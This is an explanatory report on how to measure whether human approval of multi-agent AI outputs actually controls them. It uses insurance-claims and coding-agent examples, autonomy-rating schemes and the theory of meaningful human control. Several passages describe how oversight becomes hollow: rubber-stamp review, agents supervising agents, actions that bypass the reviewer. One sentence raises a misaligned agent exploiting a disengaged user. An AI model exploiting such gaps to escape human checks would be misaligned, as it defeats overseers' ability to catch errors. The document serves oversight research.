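# Measuring the Quality of Human Review at the Boundary of Self-Supervising AI Collectives

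## Human approval at the edge of a self-supervising AI collective

Boundary review is a person's check of what a group of AI agents has produced, just before it takes effect. For example, a claims handler releases a payment that agents have calculated, or an engineer accepts a program change that agents have written and tested. It saves time, since the person reads a result instead of following the work behind it, and it lets a company say that a human made the final decision. It is harder to establish how much that decision protects anyone, because an approval takes one click whether or not the person has examined the work, and an early error may not be visible in the result.

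*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as working in a loop. A large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The tools might search a database, edit a file or send money. Words such as "plan" describe a pattern in the model's outputs and, according to the paper, do not imply human-like understanding.

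### How a collective divides and checks its work

An agent collective is a group of agents that divide up a task and pass work to one another. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes three simple arrangements. In a sequential arrangement, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In a supervisor arrangement, one agent calls on specialists as needed. In a swarm, the agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another.

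Agents in these arrangements often divide the work into planning, doing and checking. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built applications with a planner, a generator and an evaluator in sessions that ran for several hours. Cursor, which makes programming tools, tried a similar division with hundreds of agents, and Fortune (2026) likened the setup to a software team. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge agent determined at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

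A collective is self-supervising when its members check and correct one another and no person watches the intermediate steps. This checking can be less thorough than the term suggests. Cursor's team, for example, removed a judge agent to keep its system simple. It also removed an "integrator" agent responsible for quality control, because the output of hundreds of workers had to pass through it. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes the final design, in which each worker sends a written handoff, including any concerns and departures from the task, to the planner that requested the work. Other agents repair errors as they come across them. The team accepted a small, steady rate of error because a single typo could stall the whole system when every change had to be fully correct before it went in.

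That collective ran for a week, needed no human intervention once started, and made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour at its peak. Its product was a research web browser that Cursor never meant outsiders to use, so the tolerance for error did little harm. The same tolerance in a payments system would need a different justification.

### One claim from request to approval

The insurer Allianz has run a collective in Australia since July 2025 that handles only claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes an imaginary customer, Laura of Adelaide, who loses A$250 worth of food in a 20-hour outage and files a claim online. Seven agents handle the claim before any person does. The right-hand column below lists what a person could have examined at each stage, though nobody did so until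 the stage in the last row.

| Who acts | What happens | What a person could have examined |
|---|---|---|
| Planner agent | Starts the workflow | Whether the claim belongs in this workflow at all |
| Cyber agent | Oversees the workflow for data security | How the customer's data moved |
| Coverage agent | Verifies that the policy covers the loss | The policy wording |
| Weather agent | Looks for a weather event that matches the claim | The weather record for that place and date |
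| Fraud agent | Checks for signs of fraud | Any signs that the agent discounted |
| Payout agent | Determines the amount and reports it to the planner | The calculation |
| Audit agent | Reviews the process and writes a summary of the agents' decisions | The summary, set against the records beneath it |
| Claims professional | Makes the payment decision | The summary, which this person does receive |

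The process takes less than five minutes from filing to the final human review. Only the last row is a touchpoint, a moment when a person can approve, change or stop what the collective does. Allianz could have put a touchpoint at each of the other seven rows.

Suppose the weather agent matches Laura's claim to a storm that missed her suburb. If the audit agent doesn't notice, the claims professional will read a summary that wrongly lists a confirmed weather event. The mismatch is a fault, meaning an error in an output or action that a competent reviewer with full information would refuse to approve. The definition specifies full information so that it includes errors that can't be seen in the summary, even though the person reading it has no fair chance of finding them.

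This trade-off may be sensible for A$250 of spoiled food, since putting a person at all seven earlier stages would cost more than the claim. It gets worse as the sums grow, or when the same error affects thousands of claims after one storm.

Allianz's accounts also differ in how they describe the person's role. In the first, Allianz says that payout decisions are "never automated". A later one, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, emphasizes potential rejections, which go to experienced claims handlers, and dashboards that compare the AI outputs with actual claim outcomes. The two accounts are compatible, but a person who decides every payment does a different job from one who sees mainly the doubtful cases. In its German pet insurance business, Allianz processed 49.7% of claims in 2025 with full automation.

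### Four kinds of approval

People can approve each action, a plan, or the final output, or they can audit the work afterward. A company may describe any of these as human oversight.

When a person must approve each action, the agent pauses before acting. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that appears among IMDA's case studies, reads files freely but by default asks before it edits one or runs a system command, so the person can stop a mistaken deletion before it happens. The number of actions limits this approach. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors, say that as chains of action grow longer "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action".

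Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, no longer asks the user to approve each command by default. Instead, a model called a classifier sorts actions into acceptable and potentially harmful (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). Some users return to manual approval for higher-stakes work. For example, Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, verifies each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure.

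Approval of a plan comes earlier and covers more of the work. A person reads what the agents are to do and lets them begin. For complex work, IMDA suggests that the person edit the plan, since simply approving or rejecting it may be less productive. One careful review can then cover hundreds of actions, but only while the plan holds. Cursor gave up on planning everything in advance because the system struggled to readjust when new problems came up. Anyone who had approved the original plan of such a collective would soon have been responsible for work that no longer followed it.

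Boundary review is the third kind of human approval, in which a person approves the final output. At the accounting and consulting firm PwC in Singapore, three agents draft sections of internal reports, and specialists check the drafts for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on them. Unlike someone who approves single actions, these reviewers see the whole product, and they can still refuse it. But by then the agents have already made the choices that shaped the draft, including which material to retrieve and which to leave out.

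Audit happens after the work has taken effect, so it cannot stop the item under examination. It can change how the collective handles the next case, and it can lead to a reversal if the action is reversible. For example, a refund sent to the wrong customer may be recoverable, but sending a confidential letter to the wrong address cannot be undone.

Most real arrangements mix these. IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, regular audits of those approvals, and automated monitoring, which may include agents that monitor other agents. But Bengio and colleagues warn that where developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to verify both the work and the oversight.

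### Agents that run overnight

The clearest documented case of work that reaches people only when it is finished comes from OpenAI. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product that a team there built over five months without writing any code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced about a million lines. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone can inspect before they enter the main code. Single Codex runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

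Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, responds to their comments and repeats the cycle until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. It often merges the result itself. The engineers still set priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and validate outcomes, but their boundary review of any given change is optional. Humans, Lopopolo writes, "may review pull requests, but aren't required to". Lopopolo defends the light checks before merging because corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work, but adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where agents produced less. The argument suits an internal product whose mistakes the team can quickly undo.

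At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, the finished work does reach a person. The engineer Kai Zhou told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m., it ran until 5 a.m., and three pull requests were waiting for him in the morning. This was one agent with a classifier watching its actions, so it is a collective only in a loose sense, and the story comes from a vendor's account of satisfied customers. Still, it shows a reviewer receiving three proposals after seven hours of experiments and discarded attempts. One of Cursor's long runs left far more to review. Over three weeks, it rewrote part of the company's own code, with about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result passed the automated tests, but Lin noted that it "still needs careful review".

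These cases are not yet typical. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, found in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another, with the exception of coding tools that send out worker agents. Most runs were also short, at least at the start of the year. Anthropic put the median turn (one stretch of work by the agent) in Claude Code at around 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. According to Vorwerck, the change of default has since increased the time between interruptions ninefold.

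### An insurer with a thousand claims a day

The problem is easier to calculate for a fictional insurer with invented figures. Its collective resembles Allianz's, with agents that plan, check cover, look for fraud, set amounts and review one another's work, but it handles claims of every size. It settles 1,000 claims a day, of which 990 are routine and 10 are large. One person has six hours a day to approve them all.

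A reviewer who spreads six hours evenly over 1,000 claims has 21.6 seconds for each, with no pauses and no extra time for the large ones. Even a reviewer who could keep up that pace would only have time to read a short summary of each claim, not to also open the policy, study the photographs and redo the calculation.

The collective also makes one internal transfer of money a day. The transfer settles no claim, so it takes effect without entering the reviewer's queue. The insurer can truthfully report that a human approved 1,000 out of 1,000 claims, but neither number includes the transfer.

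A second hypothetical insurer has the same volume of business and the same 1,000 approvals a day. Its reviewer has the full file for every large claim, spends most of the six hours on those ten, and sends some back for correction before approving them. The transfer still bypasses the reviewer, but a colleague in the finance department must release it. The two insurers would look identical on a chart of claims approved by a human. How much human control is each collective under, and what would someone have to measure to tell them apart?

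## How autonomy ratings count human involvement

People usually compare such systems by autonomy rating, a level or number for how far an AI system acts without a person. Most ratings would be nearly the same for the two hypothetical insurers, because they are based on who must approve and how often, and at both companies a person approves every claim.

### Five levels named after the user's role

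Several later ratings borrow the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice that developers can make separately from the agent's ability. To show this, it gives one agent the same tools at every level and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

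| Level and role | What the user does in the example | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Plans and carries out the research, with suggestions and summaries from the agent | Full control of the work |
| 2, collaborator | Edits the agent's plan and keeps some tasks, such as the data analysis | Can take over the agent's tasks at any time |
| 3, consultant | Comments on the plan and findings, which the agent then revises | Can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over |
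| 4, approver | Supplies passwords and confirms the format of the report | Can approve or reject when the agent stops to ask |
| 5, observer | Reads the activity log | Can only shut everything off |

Both insurers' reviewers are approvers, as is anyone who signs off on consequential actions, whether that person studies each one for an hour or approves it at once. Feng and colleagues recognize this gap in some of their open questions about level 4, though the answers would not change an agent's level. They ask how to keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", which here means approving without a check that could have led to a refusal. They also ask how a misaligned agent might exploit a disengaged user, and how an agent could reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

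The scale has spread anyway. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to help sort a company's agents by risk. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 30 products using public information, without experimental testing, and found that many span several levels. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is rated at levels 1 to 3 while someone designs an agent and at level 5 once an event such as a data change can start the agent. Breeze requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. How much humans are involved therefore depends on how each customer sets up the product, which a rating of the product can't capture.

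### Certificates and the least help needed

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it behaves at the stated level and no higher. A third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate would need renewal.

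For the tests, they suggest an assisted evaluation, which looks for the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a pass mark, T. The agent first attempts the tasks alone and rates level 5 if it reaches T. If it falls short, a standby user joins and gives only the approvals and rejections typical of level 4. The next round adds the advice typical of level 3, and so on until the agent passes. Suppose an agent scores 60% alone, 72% with approvals and rejections, and 85% with advice added. It rates level 3 if T is 80% and level 4 if T is 70%.

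*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed a large difference in staff time.

An assisted evaluation measures how much help the agent needs, but the helper's skill also affects the result and isn't recorded in it. If the standby user approves bad steps, the agent misses T and the tester moves on to closer human involvement. Careless reviewing would then produce a lower autonomy level, which looks like tighter human control. The procedure is also hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from ability, since a stronger model in the same design would need less help and so receive a higher level.

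### When the user is another AI

In this scheme, an agent's user is the person or AI that issues the initial request for its services. If someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user. The standby user in an assisted evaluation can also be an AI.

This makes sense for engineers who want to know how agents will work together. Feng and colleagues note that a system of only level 1 agents would stall because every agent would be waiting for an operator, while a system of only level 5 agents might be hard to steer or audit. But it becomes a problem when someone takes a low level as evidence that a person is in charge.

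The hypothetical insurer's collective could have seven agents. Six are specialists that act only when the seventh, a planner, calls on them. The planner acts only on step-by-step instructions from an intake agent in another department. All seven could correctly hold level 1 certificates, which indicate the closest supervision. Yet if each claim involves 40 approvals of one agent by another and one by a person, people give only 1,000 of the day's 41,000 approvals, or about 2.4%.

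The definition also leaves out the reviewer, who matters most at the boundary. At Allianz, the customer's claim starts the agents' work, and the claims professional who approves the payment has made no request of them. Read strictly, the level describes the agents' relationship with someone other than the reviewer.

One remedy is to rate the collective as well as its members, and to count human and AI users separately. *The CASE Framework* (2026) supports rating the collective with a formula for the risk of a group of agents. The formula adds each agent's individual risk, the risk from its interaction with each of the others, and the risk from interactions among three or more. For seven agents, the second part has 42 terms because each agent is paired with the other six, and tests of one agent at a time miss all of them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and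 Control* (2026) likewise recommends that testers establish confidence again after the agents are combined. Both proposals are right to assess the group, but a hurried approval could still count as a full one in a group certificate.

### Reading oversight from the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate systems by inspecting their orchestration code, the software that routes messages among models, tools and people. Inspecting the code without running it is cheaper and safer than watching an unfamiliar agent act. In their trial, three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents: AutoGen Studio, Composio, Sibyl System, Dream Team, GraphRag_Ollama, AutoTx, Letta, h2oGPT, Langflow and GPT-Academic.

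The scores cover two attributes of impact (what the system could do) and three of oversight (how people can direct and monitor it). Each attribute has three grades. The table gives the lowest and highest grades, along with the raters' agreement measured by kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at highest | Kappa |
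|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Runs code, so can take arbitrary actions | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | Access to the internet and the local machine | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed interactions between agents | Unlimited interactions | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Agents always consult the user | Agents never consult the user | 7 | 0.65 |
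| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

The overall kappa was 0.64, which the researchers call substantial agreement. Agreement was weakest for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools that the framework's settings don't show. This disagreement matters because the available actions determine how much harm a missed error can do. On observability, the raters found it hard to distinguish logs that help a developer from information that makes a user aware of what is happening, which is what a reviewer at the boundary needs.

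Raters agree better on human involvement, but they are agreeing about a setting. Each AutoGen agent has a parameter that sets whether it seeks human input always, only at termination, or never. An inspector can read this parameter reliably without knowing what the person will see. Cihon and colleagues also acknowledge that one agent may talk with the user while running numerous sub-agents that never wait for human input, so a system with a human in the loop may still have complex, opaque interactions among its agents. They write that knowing the intended users' needs and competence would help, but code inspection cannot provide this information.

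The paper describes two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama, as each having one sub-agent that requires a person, while the sub-agents that do the work run without one. Yet in the final scores, GraphRag_Ollama always consults the user and Dream Team never does, although the paper's coding rule places mixed settings in the middle of the human-in-the-loop scale. Raters can evidently agree on the settings of individual agents and still have no settled way to rate a system with one supervised member.

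The researchers also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They say the answer may depend on which actions require approval. A simple count of approvals would show more human involvement for the agent that needs approval after every click.

### Counting what users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines what people did, rather than what their settings allowed, using records from Claude Code and from the public API that other companies use to build on Anthropic's models. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn on full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%.

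Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and a good reason not to treat fewer approvals as proof of less supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

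The counts are weaker evidence of careful supervision. A user can stop the same mistake by refusing an action or by interrupting it, so someone who switches from refusing to interrupting raises the interruption rate without catching more mistakes. The experienced users may also differ from the others in ways that have little to do with experience. The study covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day.

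The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* drew a less flattering conclusion from the same figures, that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points. Experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the count does not distinguish users who watched closely and found nothing wrong from users who were not watching.

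Some interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, Claude classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If those shares held for experienced users, they would add context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

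On the public interface, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) for the simplest tasks, but in only 67% for highly complex ones. Claude made these judgments too. Manual checks showed that it was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds. The figures can also miss human involvement, because Anthropic sees each call in isolation and cannot observe a review that happens later in a customer's own system. Boundary review happens at that later stage, so these figures cannot be used to measure how common or how good it is.

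Averages can also hide whether humans were involved in the cases that matter. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Those figures are consistent with a human watching all of the irreversible actions or none of them.

### Ratings built for many agents

Ratings from 2026 deal better with groups of agents. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a guide for software engineers, separates how much one agent may do on its own from how many agents run and who coordinates them. At the top of its scale, a manager agent assigns and checks other agents' work, and people handle exceptions.

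Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, draw a financial institution's agents as a graph, with a link wherever one depends on another. If an agent fails validation, the system blocks every agent downstream of it. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. The graph covers the whole collective, but each agent gets its own autonomy score, from 1, when every action needs explicit approval, to 5, when nobody reviews individual actions. A daily human review of the logs scores 3. An agent whose only action is to pay claims would therefore score 1, the best possible, if a reviewer had 21.6 seconds to approve each claim, but 3 if a person studied the logs every evening.

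*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) does measure unsupervised contact between agents. Its "social autonomy" score is the number of messages an agent starts on its own, divided by that number plus the number of human-directed messages plus one. An agent that starts 99 messages and receives no human direction scores 0.99. This score would reveal any unprompted contact among the seven closely supervised agents in the earlier example. Another component, "executive autonomy", is the probability that an agent acts outside the scope of human approval. The paper also proves a limit on accountability that holds even if the humans are perfectly rational. Allowing for perfect rationality strengthens the theorem, but anyone who used the model as a rating would ignore the difference between careful and careless reviewers.

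In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) first assess what a system can do and then decide how much of it to allow, given the risk and whether people can reverse its actions. They note that people can undo code saved to a repository but not commands sent to an industrial chemical process. A company may therefore limit even a very capable system to the paper's middle level, "eyes on", where people supervise the agents' actions. The label describes what the supervisor should do, so the company would need other evidence that anyone does it.

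Some measures reduce human involvement to a single ratio. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems for chemistry, supplements its autonomy levels with the number of mandatory human gates divided by the number of consequential decisions. For the two insurers, suppose each claim counts as one decision and the daily transfer counts as another. The insurer with the hurried reviewer has 1,000 gates for 1,001 decisions, or 99.9%. The insurer whose reviewer concentrates on the large claims, and whose finance department releases the transfer, has 100%. The two ratios differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, entirely because of the transfer.

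*Avatar Intelligence* (2026) treats human oversight only as a burden. Its index takes the value the agent delivers and subtracts a penalty for every unit of human burden, including supervision time. A reviewer who stopped reading the files would therefore raise the score until missed errors reduced the measured value.

The more promising measures capture what human involvement changes. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, reports the human share of steps but cautions that a higher share does not necessarily mean better performance. It also reports a rescue rate, the fraction of tasks agents fail alone that are completed once a human participates. If agents fail 40 tasks alone and 10 of those are completed with human help, the rate is 25%. The rate leaves out any sound work that the human spoils. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) asks evaluators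 to measure detection and the quality of interventions, instead of recording that an approval button exists.

Osmani suggests tracking the defect escape rate, which measures how many faults get past review. It could distinguish the two insurers, because the reviewer who opens the files should let fewer faults through on the large claims. But it includes only faults that someone later discovers, so a company that never looked for them would have a rate of zero.

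## What makes human control meaningful

Campaigners against autonomous weapons confronted the problem of meaningless human approval long before AI agents began settling insurance claims. Once launched, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. A government could promise to keep a person "in the loop" and then assign someone who did not know what the weapon was aiming at. *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), which the British nonprofit Article 36 prepared for a UN meeting in Geneva, gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and has no other information.

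*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the nonprofit Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control". Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, rest the idea on two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a button in response to a computer's indication, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense.

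Supporters of the principle disagreed about when a person must exercise control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe one camp that wanted a human operator to decide close in time to each attack. The scholar Roorda thought that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before deploying the weapon, even if nobody takes part in the attack. Boundary review resembles the first position, and approval of a plan resembles the second.

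Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that neither side could settle the matter without a theory of control, and they took one from the philosophy of free will. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are morally responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. The process that led to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that strong reasons against acting would have led the person not to act in a broad enough range of circumstances. The process must also be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia who can't go outside to help a stranger fails the first condition, even though they recognise the reason to help. Someone who acts because they were brainwashed fails the second.

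### Tracking the reasons for a refusal

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these conditions to machines by treating a machine and the people around it as a single decision-making process. Reason-responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, which says that the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the final effect.

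They borrow the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which they explain with a tennis match. A viewer sees Federer serve for the Wimbledon title against Nadal, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. The real match later resumes and Federer wins it. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but on Nozick's account it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

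An approval can be right by the same kind of luck. Suppose 20 of the hypothetical insurer's 1,000 daily claims contain a fault, and the reviewer approves all 1,000. The reviewer is right 98% of the time, and would be right every time on a day without faults. But tracking depends on whether the reviewer would have refused a claim if it had been faulty and approved it if it had been sound. This reviewer approves every sound claim, but has a catch rate, the share of faulty items a reviewer stops, of zero. A company usually has to run deliberate tests to learn a reviewer's catch rate.

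A reviewer can also reject claims for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had it. Similarly, a reviewer who sends back claims with untidy summaries might do well for months if the agents' errors tend to come with untidy writing, but would miss an error in a well-written summary.

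Even an attentive reviewer gives the insurer limited tracking if they can only veto final outputs. The veto applies only to outputs that reach the reviewer, so it can't stop the daily internal transfer. It also can't correct a bad output. If the agents set a payment too low, the reviewer can refuse it, but the customer is no better off if the agents return the same figure an hour later. Anyone testing for tracking should therefore follow refused items to their final outcome.

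The condition also applies to the whole system, so it is a poor measure of the reviewer's own contribution. If the fraud agent stopped all 20 faulty claims before they reached the queue, the system would respond well to the company's reasons even if the reviewer approved everything without reading it. To learn what the approval adds, someone would have to compare the faults that take effect with and without the reviewer.

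Tracking does not guarantee a good outcome either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it. An insurer whose agents underpay customers because its managers want them to could also meet the tracking condition, at least if the managers' reasons are the ones that count. The theory does not settle whose reasons are relevant, and customers and managers would presumably disagree.

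### Tracing an approval to someone who can answer for it

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

One person needs to have both the understanding and the responsibility, because an organisation can easily split them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody satisfies the condition. At the insurer, the engineers might know that the weather agent often confuses neighbouring suburbs and expect the claims professional to notice, while the claims professional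 accepts responsibility for every payment but believes that the weather match is reliable. The wrong payment would go out even if each gave an honest account of their part.

An interviewer could test this by asking the approver which kinds of claims the collective gets wrong, what happens to a customer after a wrong decision, and who would have to explain the decision. The interviewer could then compare the answers with the error records and the engineers' accounts. The error can't be traced to an approver who has never heard of the weather agent's weakness.

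Tracing can also lead back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to operators, who have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must not make that check unduly difficult. A reviewer who accepts a queue that allows 21.6 seconds per claim may therefore bear some responsibility, but the manager who set the pace bears more, especially if the reviewer could not refuse the job.

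On this theory, the person in control does not have to be near the final action, so a designer or a manager could satisfy tracing for a collective that runs overnight. But following a procedure on paper is not enough. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon has to consider, among other things, its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, and the risk that an enemy takes over its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do all this merely because the rules tell them to.

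### Conditions that someone can check

Tracking and tracing are hard to use as engineering requirements. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) derives four properties from them, using self-driving cars and automated hiring as examples.

The first property is an explicit boundary around the morally loaded situations in which the system ought to operate, which may be narrower than the range it can technically handle. For the insurer, this could be a written list of claims that the agents must not settle, such as those involving a death, and an auditor could count how many of these the agents settled anyway. The second is that people and AI agents have compatible representations. If the weather agent records a "confirmed event" for any storm within 50 kilometres, and the reviewer takes that to mean a storm at the customer's address, their representations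 are incompatible. The third is that a person's responsibility is proportionate to their ability and authority to control the system. Someone can check this by comparing the reviewer's job description with the controls and hours the reviewer has. The fourth is an explicit link between the actions of the AI agents and the actions of people who are aware of their responsibility. An auditor could pick a payment and check whether the records lead to such a person.

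These properties describe a whole system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the overseer instead. They take risk reduction as the main purpose of oversight and argue that a person is effective at it if and only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | Meaning | How a boundary reviewer might lack it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
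| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Refused claims go back into the queue and another employee releases them | The share of refused items that later take effect unchanged |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, the risk and what would reduce it | The summary omits the policy wording | Whether the reviewer can explain a decision from the material supplied, and which files the reviewer opened |
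| Self-control | The person can choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping attention on the task | The reviewer is exhausted by the fifth hour | Decisions early and late in a shift, and whether the reviewer can pause the queue |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | A bonus depends on the number of claims approved | Pay, targets, and the extra work that a refusal causes |

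The first condition excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that everyone ignores by default. An unattractive option still counts as real. A reviewer who could halt all payments, at great cost to the company, has causal power even if they never need to use it.

Intentions are the hardest to observe, so the check in the table is indirect. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfairness in the hiring system, two duties that may conflict. Reporting duties can have a similar effect, because some people will stop overriding the system if they have to file a report when they override it but not when they accept its output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to designing oversight jobs and concedes that designers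 may not be able to prevent ill intentions, although motivating and satisfying work could make good ones more likely.

Sterz and colleagues say the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. This separates responsibility from effectiveness, which tracing keeps close together. For example, a reviewer who knowingly approves bad claims for a bribe is fully responsible for them but useless as a safeguard.

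The four conditions can help explain why a reviewer misses faults, but they can't establish that a reviewer catches enough of them. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They also define sufficient knowledge as whatever overseers need to know to achieve their objectives. A company can't tell from a training record whether its reviewers know that much, so it has to see how they do on faulty work.

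### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table paraphrases this list and adds possible evidence for each ability. It uses the text that Sterz and colleagues analysed, a corrected version of the one Parliament approved in March 2024.

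| What the overseer must be able to do | Possible evidence at the boundary |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Reviewers' predictions of where the agents will fail, compared with past failures |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence | Whether reviewers write down a view of their own before they see the recommendation |
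| Interpret the output correctly | Several reviewers' explanations of the same summary, compared with the full file |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The steps and permissions needed to refuse an item, compared with those needed to approve it |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A drill that records how long the agents take to halt and what they complete in the meantime |

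Much of this corresponds to causal power and epistemic access. Another article requires the organisation using the system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find little that corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law regulates conduct, though large penalties give people a reason to comply. They also point out that the list in Article 14 covers understanding the system's output but not its input. This omission is serious for a reviewer who receives only the last agent's summary, because the summary may be clear but based on the wrong storm.

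The list also concerns what people can do rather than what they actually do. A company could give its reviewers good training and a working stop button, and have evidence for most rows of the table, while the reviewers approved everything unread. Such a company might still fail the broader requirement that oversight be effective, but Sterz and colleagues expect courts to take years to decide what "effective" means.

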